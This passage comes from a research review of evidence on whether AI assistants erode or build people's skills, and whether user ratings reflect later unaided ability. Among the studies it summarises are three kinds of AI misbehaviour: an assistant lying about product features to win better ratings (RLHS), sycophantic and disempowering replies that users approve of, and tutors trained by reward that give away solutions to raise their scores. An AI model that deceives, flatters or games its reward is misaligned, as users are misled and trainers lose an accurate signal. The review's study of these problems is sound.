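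The two groups' scores differed most on debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into and had to fix more errors while they worked, including errors in how they used Trio. Anthropic, which ran the trial, suspects they learned to debug this way. The company sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

The newsletter Engineer's Codex objects that the quiz had no code-writing questions, which it says favoured people who had worked by hand. That seems doubtful, since people who had barely written any Trio code would probably have struggled to write it unaided. The newsletter's stronger objection is that the trial measured how much people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial. They took the quiz straight afterwards, and engineers who went on using Trio for months might have caught up.

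The trial is good evidence that engineers who had this assistant understood less of what they had just built. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, asks whether it also proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded. It doesn't, because the AI group was not slower and a quiz on one library doesn't test general ability.

### Delegating and asking why

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

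| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

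The 12 people who asked for some kind of explanation averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average for people who had no AI. Asking questions may have protected their learning, but it doesn't seem to have improved it much.

These engineers chose how to use the assistant, and a programmer who doesn't understand the task is more likely to ask it to fix her errors. The four people who did this were the slowest as well as the lowest scorers, which suggests that they were struggling anyway. The groups are also tiny. The 86% is an average of two people, and if one of them had scored 47 points lower, it would have been 62.5%, below the 65% the researchers required to call a pattern high-scoring. The researchers used quiz results to divide the patterns into high- and low-scoring ones, so the division isn't separate evidence that the patterns matter. Anthropic says that this part of the analysis does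 not establish cause and effect.

### Puzzles with part of the answer

At the University of California, Irvine, researchers did vary the help at random, though with logic puzzles instead of code. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, asked 132 adults with degrees to put six objects in order by following a set of clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again:

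- 42 people had no help.
- 47 people could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object in each puzzle.
- 43 people could ask it for the positions of three.

The AI was always right, and people who asked it for help lost a fifth of a point if they went on to solve the puzzle. The researchers scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute.

People who could learn three positions did better than the unaided group while they had the AI, and about as well after they lost it. Those who could learn only one position did no better with the AI and did worse afterwards, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. This is some evidence against the view that smaller hints leave people with more skill. Wu and colleagues suspect that one position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. It was also a poor hint, because the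 AI picked the object at random and sometimes repeated information already in the clues, whereas a tutor who saw where someone was stuck could give a more useful one.

The average for three positions combined opposite results for stronger and weaker starters. Among people who had started above the median, those with this help ended at 5.19 correct objects per minute, compared with 4.82 for similar people without AI. Among those who had started below it, people with the help ended at 2.63, compared with 3.36 without AI. The weaker starters asked for help on more of the puzzles than the stronger ones (37% against 22%) and spent less of their time working alone. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

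*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) includes a follow-up with 124 people. Some had no help, while others could ask for one position to be revealed at a time, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. People with the smaller deduction asked about twice as often as those with the larger one. Between the first and last phases, they improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people with the larger deduction and 1.95 for people without help. This order is consistent with easy access reducing learning, but even the largest gap could be due to chance. If the conditions made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur about one time in five.

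How long people thought before asking predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. An extra minute of working alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster answers. But people chose how long to think, so this result, like the six patterns in the coding trial, doesn't establish that thinking longer caused the improvement.

### What a programmer still needs to know

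AI agents, which write, run and correct code with little supervision, now produce much of the code in commercial products. An engineer may therefore have little need to remember Trio's commands. The office worker with the sales spreadsheet loses nothing if she forgets whether a function is called "merge" or "join", because the agent can supply the name.

Suppose, though, that one branch has listed the same umbrella twice in its product file. A program that matches each sale to every row with the same product name will run without an error but count those umbrella sales twice, so its total will be too high. To catch the mistake, she has to know that a repeated name can duplicate a sale, but she doesn't need to know syntax. Code reading and debugging, two of the main subjects of the Trio quiz, are closer to what she needs.

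*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study from October, separates familiar work that AI speeds up from work that developers could not do before. The second kind is harder to check. An engineer who uses an agent to build her first phone app has no earlier apps of her own to compare it with, so she can't rely on skills she already had.

*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, a June 2026 review, argues for teaching judgement and verification. It cites one finding that about 40% of the programs AI generated for security-sensitive tasks had weaknesses, and another that people with AI help wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. Those results come from much older assistants, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate the rate for current ones.

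Limited evidence suggests that knowledge still helps when an agent writes the code. The online guide *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of coding sessions by about 235,000 people. Novices' sessions had a verified success rate of 15%, compared with 28–33% for people with more expertise. But experts may choose better-defined tasks, and Anthropic judged people's expertise from the sessions themselves, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

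Some skills may be worth keeping whatever the agents can do. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the information scientist Kevin Crowston proposes a few "non-negotiable" skills, including verifying a calculation and writing clearly. He argues that people need them to account for their actions. This argument is weaker for debugging than it looks, because an engineer could account for a program by showing that a more reliable AI reviewer had checked it.

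Until reviewers are that good, employers need people who can debug. If Anthropic is right about how the engineers without AI learned to debug, trainees who never write code miss that practice, but they might get it by looking for errors planted in an agent's code. Researchers could test this by having one group of trainees write programs and another review them for the same number of hours, then asking both groups to repair a program they hadn't seen.

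### When the support software went down

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer-support agents at a software company who answered chat questions about payroll, taxes and account access while an AI model suggested replies. Productivity rose 15% with the AI. The researchers used outages to examine whether this rise depended on having the AI, and found that agents kept some of their improvement when it was down.

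The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One happened on 10 September 2020, when an engineer's test crashed the system. The researchers couldn't tell which individual chats had ended with the problem solved, so they compared how long chats lasted.

Compared with before agents had the AI, chats were about 10–15% shorter while it was working and about 15–25% shorter during outages. The estimates are noisy, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had easier problems, so the larger drop may not mean that agents did better without the AI. The pattern over time is more informative. During outages one month after agents got the AI, they were hardly faster than they had been before they had it. During outages after three months, they were clearly faster. Easier problems should have helped in both cases, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

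That looks like learning, though the evidence has limits. The researchers' standard estimates adjust for how long each agent has been in the job, which partly addresses the concern that people simply improve with experience. But a shorter chat is not always better, since an agent can also save time by hurrying a customer.

Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely in their first month got faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. In the coding trial, the people who relied most on the assistant had the lowest scores. People in both studies chose how much to rely on the AI, so neither pattern proves that reliance was the cause. Still, a difference between the two jobs could explain the opposite results. An agent who sends a suggested reply can learn from reading it, as people did from reading a finished cover letter, and from seeing how the customer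 reacts, whereas an engineer who pastes in working code sees only that it works.

The agents also kept practising. Even on normal days, the AI made no suggestions in 30–40% of chats, and agents followed only about 38% of the suggestions it did make. They had also received little teaching before the AI was introduced. Managers reviewed a few chats in a short weekly session and often told agents only to be quicker. An apprentice who already has an attentive teacher might gain much less from an AI. The suggestions were also mostly good. If they had been wrong in some consistent way, the agents who followed them might have learned the mistake, as medical students did with a biased AI.

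### Colonoscopies without the AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied specialists in Poland who were already skilled at colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). They then got an AI system that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but had it only on some days.

In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The rate fell by about a fifth, and if this reflects missed adenomas, some patients went home with growths that a doctor should have removed.

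The detection rate also depends on the patients. Suppose the doctors always find an adenoma in three quarters of the people who have one. If 38% of patients have one, the rate is 28.5%, and if 30% do, it is 22.5%. A change in the patients alone could therefore produce the whole fall. A shift that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. For example, staff might have booked higher-risk patients on days when the AI was available, leaving healthier patients for the other days. Busier clinics or tired doctors could also lower the rate. A before-and-after comparison can't separate such changes from the effect of the AI unless it also follows similar doctors who never had the AI.

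Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of such tools can make doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without them. That would make doctors worse at working alone, but it differs from forgetting what an adenoma looks like. A doctor whose attention has slipped might recover within days of being told about it, whereas one who can no longer recognise a flat growth would need retraining.

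In June 2026, Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, was still calling for more studies to confirm the effect. Hospitals could run a stronger study by introducing the AI on randomly chosen dates and comparing hospitals that have it with those still waiting. They could also show doctors the same recorded colonoscopies before and after the AI is introduced, which would rule out a change in the patients as the cause.

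### Beginners and experts

The economist David Autor and six Google researchers recruited 133 patent lawyers, both beginners and experts, from 11 US firms for a randomised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). The registered plan was to give about two thirds of the lawyers a drafting tool and training in how to use it, and to have raters score the work without knowing who had used AI (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*).

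Lawyers with the tool wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. At the end, everyone also corrected patent drafts without AI. Those who had used the tool did better by 0.32 standard deviations on average, according to the newsletter The Signal. Senior lawyers gained 0.45. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, though more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues think the AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Autor told Fortune young professionals should beware of an "illusion of competence".

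The trial tested too few juniors to support that conclusion. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, seven of them in the comparison group, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With 17 people against seven, chance could move the average difference by about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the trial detecting it. Nearly a third of all the lawyers dropped out. Google both paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

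Another study of legal work found a gain among beginners. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes students who used AI early on to understand unfamiliar legal sources and later did better when working without it. The blog Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also had AI, but only for final editing, so the result is more about when to use AI than whether to use it.

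The best evidence on beginners over several years comes from competitive programming. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for traces of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among most users, those with more of these traces improved slightly less after ChatGPT's release, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. There was no reliable difference among people who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores.

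Yao attributes this to the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so filter out people who have AI do their practice for them, but not people who practise with its help. This is plausible, but the traces of AI use are ambiguous. A programmer who solves more problems at the first attempt may be using AI, practising on easier problems or improving.

Most of this evidence is about learning a skill. The professional engineers in the coding trial were new to Trio, so their low scores reflect what they hadn't learned rather than skills they had lost. Among the support agents, the least skilled fifth gained most while the AI was working, solving 36% more problems per hour. The best agents solved no more than before, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. The outage results do not show how much of the least skilled agents' extra gain would have remained without the AI.

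The evidence that experts lose skills is thinner. It comes mainly from two studies, one of the Polish doctors and one of the accountants who had relied on automated, non-AI software, and neither assigned people at random. The senior patent lawyers, who were in a randomised trial, got better. But three months is a short time to forget work they had done for years, especially while they were still reading and correcting drafts. Bainbridge's warning, by contrast, was about plant operators who had gone years without practice.

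To test for losses on that scale, an employer would have to keep some experts away from AI for years, and few would agree to that. It would be easier to have every expert do one unaided task each quarter and track the scores, ideally in offices that adopt AI at different times. The tests would have to begin before each office adopts AI, to establish how good the experts were beforehand.

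## Do users' ratings reflect what they can do later?

Testing what people can do without an assistant takes time and money, whereas developers can collect ratings while people use their products. If users gave higher ratings to help that left them more capable, developers could train on the ratings instead. People sometimes prefer help that makes them think, but students and chatbot users have also been happy with help that taught them less. The studies that compare what users think of an assistant with how well they later work without it are small.

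### Seventy raters against ten points on a test

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It assumes that each answer has a score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other. For a finished script F and a guided answer G, it is

P(F over G) = exp(r(F)) / (exp(r(F)) + exp(r(G))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(F) − r(G))))

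Here r is the reward model's score, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The formula has the same form as the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised as a model of human choice, but here it only turns votes into scores for training.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the finished script. Training adjusts the two scores to make those 100 choices as likely as possible, which means finding the P that minimises

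−0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P)

The minimum is at P = 0.7, so the reward model predicts the same split that the raters produced. Solving the first formula for the difference in scores gives

r(F) − r(G) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Suppose the developer also tests people a week later, and those who received the guided answer score 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer could add the later score to the reward, multiplied by a weight, w. The guided answer then gets the higher reward only if 0.10 × w is more than 0.85, so w has to be above about 8.5. At a weight of 8.5, ten percentage points on the later test count as much as a 70–30 majority of raters. This weight is larger than the one in the earlier spreadsheet example because the units are different.

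| Raters who prefer the finished answer | Difference in reward | Weight needed if guidance adds 10 points | Weight needed if it adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22 | 44 |

A developer who trains only on ratings sets w to zero. Raters choose before the later test, so their choices can reflect its result only if they guess it.

Training can also turn a moderate majority into near-unanimity. Developers often train an assistant to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with. If that model gave each answer half the time, the theoretical optimum would give finished and guided answers in the ratio

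(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/k) to 1

where k is the strength of the penalty. When k is 1, the assistant gives the finished answer 70% of the time, like the raters. When k is 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, and the 30 raters who wanted guidance would almost never get it. Real training usually stops short of the optimum and includes other rewards, so the effect in a product would be less extreme.

### Ratings of teachers

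For decades, universities have asked students to rate their teaching, and researchers have compared those ratings with what the students learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) studied 149 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one class, a random half heard a polished lecture while the rest covered the same material by solving problems in small groups. The two halves swapped for a second topic. After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a test.

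The students felt they had learned more from the lecture, by about half a standard deviation, but they scored about half a standard deviation higher after the class in which they solved problems. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a smooth lecture makes people overestimate how much they have understood, while people who struggle with a problem think they aren't learning. The office worker could be misled in the same way by a finished script, because it is easy to mistake code that runs and comes with a clear explanation for code she could write herself.

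The physics test came right after the class, so it measured a short-run difference. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used much longer records, covering more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires them to take more advanced courses afterwards.

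In introductory calculus, professors whose students did well in the course tended to get better ratings. But students of the better-rated professors tended to do worse in later courses that built on calculus. The academy assigned students at random, so this was not because better-rated professors attracted weaker students. One possible explanation is that some professors taught closely to the calculus exam, while others spent more time on ideas that mattered later. Students finishing calculus could see how well they had done on the exam, but not how well prepared they were for later engineering courses.

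Neither study involved AI, and a professor differs from a chatbot in many ways. But these students had enrolled to learn, and they had more time to judge their teachers than a rater has to compare two replies. If they often misjudged which teaching would help them more, people rating AI answers could easily make a similar mistake.

### Playing with an assistant, then alone

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve a board-game puzzle with an assistant and then similar puzzles alone. In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four. In the second, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello, in which two players fill a 64-square board with discs and the one with more discs at the end wins. None of them considered themselves skilled at the game. The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, the best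 next move each time. They told it to act as a coach, but it could also give the move to anyone who asked.

A panel of AI models then labelled people's messages. "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities" counted as thinking aloud, and "What should I do now?" counted as asking for the solution. The table shows the correlation between the share of each kind of message and people's scores in Othello. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 or −1 would mean a perfect one.

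| Kind of message | Score with the assistant | Score alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked for solutions did better while they had the assistant and worse without it. In Connect Four, too, people who did well alone had thought aloud more often.

Participants rated the assistant before they played alone. In Othello, those who later scored at or above the median rated its ease of use 4.03 out of 5, while those who scored below the median rated it 4.39. Training on these ratings would therefore have favoured the conversations of people who did worse afterwards.

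That difference is weak evidence, however, because it was one of 14 comparisons that Li and colleagues made without adjusting for the number of tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up about one time in six. The two groups did not differ reliably on whether the assistant's replies matched what they wanted, and in Connect Four neither rating differed reliably. Ease of use is also different from helpfulness. Asking an assistant to explain why a move failed leads to a harder conversation than asking where to play next.

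The link between thinking aloud and later scores is stronger, but it doesn't prove that thinking aloud helped. People who explain their reasoning may simply pay more attention to the board. Li and colleagues found that earlier skill, measured by each person's first move, their confidence in it and their own view of their ability, did not explain the link. But these measures barely predicted unaided scores even among 100 other people who played without AI throughout, so they can't rule out a difference in ability or attention. On average, people who had used the assistant did about as well alone as people who never had it, finishing with 0.25 more discs per game (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09).

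Two players gave ratings that did not match how well they later played alone. One opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This player narrowly won with the assistant and strongly agreed that it was easy to use, but averaged only 24 discs alone. The other asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, and lost badly with the assistant, finishing with 19 discs. Alone, this player averaged 36, which tied for the best score in the study, but described the assistant as "not helpful" because it kept saying to think about the opponent's options instead of naming the best move and a general strategy.

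Li and colleagues chose these two players as extreme cases, so they aren't typical. But both players' ratings make sense as reports on the game they had just played. More generally, people who later did well alone had rated their own success with the assistant at 2.72 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for the others. People who scored higher with the assistant also tended to score lower without it. The ratings may have been fairly accurate about how people did with the assistant and still have been higher for those who could do less alone.

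*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with three versions designed to make users think more. Each of 85 people at European universities used one of the four to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those with the ordinary assistant felt they understood a lot but learned the least. The version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains without making people correspondingly more frustrated.

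This resembles the physics result, but each version had only about 21 people, so the ranking of the four versions could change in a larger study. How well people think they understood is also not quite the same as how they rate the assistant, though it very likely affects their rating.

### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had far more data, including over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe something false, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, call a user's partner "toxic", or write every message a user sends to someone they are dating.

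An AI model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement a conversation that a person graded mild and the model graded moderate. The analysis of ratings depended on the line between those two levels.

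For each of the three risks, conversations graded moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. This held across subject areas, so the difference wasn't only because people who discuss relationships rate more generously than people who discuss software. But ratings were well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values or judgement. Users marked the assistant down for harm they had noticed, but ratings stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and showed no sign of doubting it.

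Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who rate replies may not be typical users. The study also didn't measure what anyone could do later. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by her abilities. Someone who lets an assistant write a public comment that misstates her views may still be able to write her own. A sailor who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered in their sense. The results therefore show that users can approve of replies that go against their interests, but not that approval fails to reflect what users can later do alone. The risks were also concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

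Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, and the results were less worrying than the raw ratings. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the ones the reward model scored highest. Picking from a larger number of replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset some of users' preference for disempowering replies. A developer who wanted fewer such replies would still have needed another signal.

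Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with and flatter its users, is a similar case. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. Most (54.6%) chose to continue with the agreeable one, mainly because they felt it understood them, not because they thought its advice was better. In a separate three-week experiment, people with an agreeable assistant found their conversations more helpful than people with a neutral one did, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). These satisfaction ratings don't directly measure skill.

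### Guidance that people like

People don't always prefer the finished answer. Ahn and colleagues built an expert-like chatbot for chart designers, and most of the people who tried it preferred it to an ordinary one. They rated it 4.16 out of 5 for making them aware of their own design decisions, compared with 2.92 for the ordinary chatbot. The exception was people evaluating a design, 64% of whom preferred the ordinary chatbot, but that group had only about 11 people.

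One participant who preferred the ordinary chatbot had already finished the design and told the researchers, "I just wanted answers." That preference may have been sensible, since someone who needs a quick check on a finished chart has less need to discuss its purpose than someone who hasn't decided what the chart should show.

Programmers also tended to prefer the Empower assistant, which wrote less of their code, but that study did not test what they could do afterwards. They may have preferred it because its shorter suggestions were less distracting, which would not mean that it taught them anything.

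On some tasks, people learn as much from the answer they prefer as from the alternative. In the cover-letter experiments, people who only read a finished example wrote about as well afterwards as people who had practised with an AI tool. If 70% of raters preferred a finished letter, the developer could provide one without reducing what users could do later. Preference and later ability conflict only on tasks where people learn less from the answer they prefer, and a developer can't identify those tasks from the ratings alone.

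### Waiting before asking for a rating

After its trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to pay more attention to long-term satisfaction. An obvious way to do this is to ask for ratings later. A developer could ask the office worker on the second Monday how helpful the first Monday's answer was. If she had just spent an hour trying to repair a script she had never read, she would probably rate the answer lower than she did the week before.

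But a delay helps only if something in the meantime shows her what she can do alone. If the script keeps working, or the assistant fixes it each time it breaks, she has no reason to change her mind. The students at the Air Force Academy had months to judge their calculus professors, and they still gave higher ratings to professors whose students tended to do worse in later courses. Ibrahim and colleagues collected ratings over three weeks, and people continued to find the agreeable assistant more helpful.

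The office worker also can't know how she would have done with the guided answer. She might blame the branch that renamed a column, or her own lack of talent for programming, and still give the assistant the highest rating. As with follow-up tasks, the developer would miss people who had learned enough to stop asking.

### Showing raters what happened

A developer could instead show people the consequences before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS*, using simulated consequences in online shopping. They point out that a shopper who rates a sales assistant straight away is rating her own forecast of how the purchase will turn out, which the assistant has just influenced. If she needs a television with 8K resolution, the assistant can earn a better rating by falsely telling her that one of the options has it.

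They trained two versions of a small language model, Llama 3 8B. A larger model played the customer and rated the conversations:

1. In ordinary training, the simulated customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended.
2. In hindsight training, the simulated customer first made a choice, such as buying one of the televisions.
3. The larger model then simulated the outcome, for example by revealing whether that television really had 8K resolution.
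4. Only then did the simulated customer say which conversation had been better.

The assistant can't improve the outcome in step 3 by exaggerating, because the outcome depends on the product, not on what the assistant says about it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, since the assistant's words don't affect the simulation's errors.

Then 200 real people each shopped with one of the two trained assistants. They rated it immediately and again after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

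| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, even though one assistant was much worse. Once people knew the outcome, they had little trouble telling the difference. This suggests that raters mainly lacked information, rather than being indifferent to the consequences.

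Applying the method to learning would be harder. A simulator can look up a television's resolution in a table of product details. To simulate the office worker's second Monday, it would have to predict how much she had learned from each answer, and experiments have found different results even for similar kinds of help. If the simulator always predicted more learning from hints than from finished work, its mistaken forecasts would train the assistant to withhold example letters that people learn from well, even though the assistant would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

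Real hindsight avoids that problem. The developer could ask the office worker to repair a short script by herself, show her how people who had received the other kind of answer did on the same task, and then ask which answer she would rather have had. Her answer would add to what the test scores alone show, because she can weigh the skill against the 55 minutes it would have taken her. If only 45% of people still preferred the finished script after seeing the results, the difference in reward would change from 0.85 to ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. The guided answer would then earn the higher reward without the developer having to choose a weight. However, every such rating requires an unaided test.

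### Asking for the goal first

Some of the conflict may come from combining raters who want different things. Suppose that 40 of the 100 raters want to learn and 60 only want the report. Of the 40 learners, 24 prefer the guided answer and 16 prefer the finished script. Of the other 60, 6 prefer the guided answer and 54 prefer the finished script. In total, 70 raters prefer the finished script, which gives the same difference of 0.85 as before.

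If everyone states a goal at the start, the reward model can learn a separate reward difference for each group. For those who only want the report, the difference is ln(54/6), or 2.20 in favour of the finished script. For the learners, it is ln(16/24), or −0.41, which favours the guided answer. Asking users for their goal removes the conflict between the two groups' ratings and gives the assistant some evidence of what each user would endorse on reflection.

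This works only if learners prefer the help that teaches them more. The physics students all wanted to learn physics, or at least pass it, but they still gave a higher rating to the class in which they learned less. Asking about their goals would have confirmed that they wanted to learn, but it wouldn't have made their ratings more accurate.

People can also be wrong about what drives their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of situations that required writing an email and asked in which one they would rather have AI draft it. On average, participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but it had no relationship with their choices. The effort of writing the email mattered most. A rule based on participants' stated reasons correctly predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices,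 compared with 61.3% for a rule based on their behaviour and 58.9% for one that gave all four factors equal weight.

Lai and colleagues conclude that developers should learn from what people do instead of what they say. That seems reasonable for drafting emails. But they measured success by how well a rule predicted people's choices, and when someone wants to learn, it is unclear whether those choices serve that goal. The office worker's plan on Friday to learn may be a poor predictor of what she requests on Monday but still the better guide to what she hopes to be able to do by the summer.

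The developer can also use the user's stated goal to choose a measure. If the office worker says she needs the report by ten, her rating at ten is a reasonable guide to whether the assistant helped. If she says she wants to learn the matching step, the developer has to find out whether she can do it alone.

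## Can an assistant be trained to raise later capacity?

One test can show whether the office worker can match the rows alone, but training an assistant on such results takes thousands of tests. The mathematics tutor that Macina, Kapur and Sachan describe in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) held 256 conversations at each training step, and a typical run had 100 steps. If the students had been people, at twenty minutes per conversation and test, the run would have taken about 8,500 hours of their time. Waiting a week before the tests at each step would have stretched the run to almost two years.

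Researchers therefore use a second language model to simulate the student, because it can easily be tested before and after every conversation. The Empower coding assistant was trained on finished programs instead, without students, but its training did not measure what programmers could do afterwards.

### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor known as TutorRL. Its student was Llama-3.1-8B, a model that solved the chosen mathematics problems between 1% and 60% of the time by itself. The two models discussed a problem, and then the student answered the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. AI judges also read the conversation and rejected it if the tutor gave away the solution or taught badly. The reward was

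reward = share of the student's answers that were correct − λ if any judge rejected the conversation

The easiest way for the tutor to raise the first part is to state the answer, since the student then only has to copy it. Suppose that on the problem about the garden of 40 square metres, the student is right 90% of the time after the tutor says "5 by 8" and 60% of the time after some hints. Hints then earn the higher reward only if λ is above 0.3. On a harder problem, where the student is right only 20% of the time after hints, λ has to be above 0.7. A penalty large enough to stop the tutor from giving the answer on easy problems can therefore be too small on hard ones.

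The table shows what happened at several settings on 500 problems the tutor had not seen in training.

| Penalty, λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 points | 29% |
| 0 | 36 points | 90% |
| 0.5 | 31 points | 25% |
| 1.0 | 25 points | 18% |
| 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |

With no penalty, training tripled the rate at which the tutor gave away solutions. A higher penalty did not always reduce giveaways, since a penalty of 0.75 produced fewer than a penalty of 1.0.

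Students take the test with the tutor's words still on the page, so it measures something closer to assisted performance than to independent capacity. A student who copies "5 by 8" from the conversation scores the same as one who can solve the problem. Some of the 36 points probably came from copying, so it would be a mistake to treat the fall to 21 as a loss caused by good teaching.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

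Macina and colleagues changed the test. They built 8,671 pairs of problems that need the same method but have different answers. One pair asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53) and of 34,034 (50). Their training method, Eduardo, uses each pair as follows:

1. Before any tutoring, the student tries the second problem 16 times. The share it gets right is "pre".
2. The tutor and the student discuss the first problem. The tutor doesn't receive the answer and has to work it out.
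3. A program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)", so the student keeps only its own messages.
4. The student tries the second problem 16 more times. The share it gets right is "post".

The tutor's score is the normalised gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

If the student goes from 0.40 to 0.70, it improves by 0.30 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 0.50. A student who goes from 0.80 to 0.90 also has a gain of 0.50. If the student gets worse, the gain is the plain difference, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 counts as −0.10.

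An AI judge also fails the conversation if the tutor says something false, leaves a mistake uncorrected, or gives away the solution. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as giving away the solution. If the conversation fails, the tutor gets −0.2, however much the student improved. The reward also shrinks when messages are too long. If every message were twice the allowed length, a gain of 0.50 would earn only 0.25.

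In a test like this, saying "5 by 8" about the first garden does not directly help with a garden of 54 square metres. The student needs the method and must have written something useful about it in its own messages.

### A tutor that kept giving away solutions

Such a test might stop a tutor from telling students the answer, even without a rule against it. To find out, Macina and colleagues trained versions of their smallest tutor with one part of the method missing.

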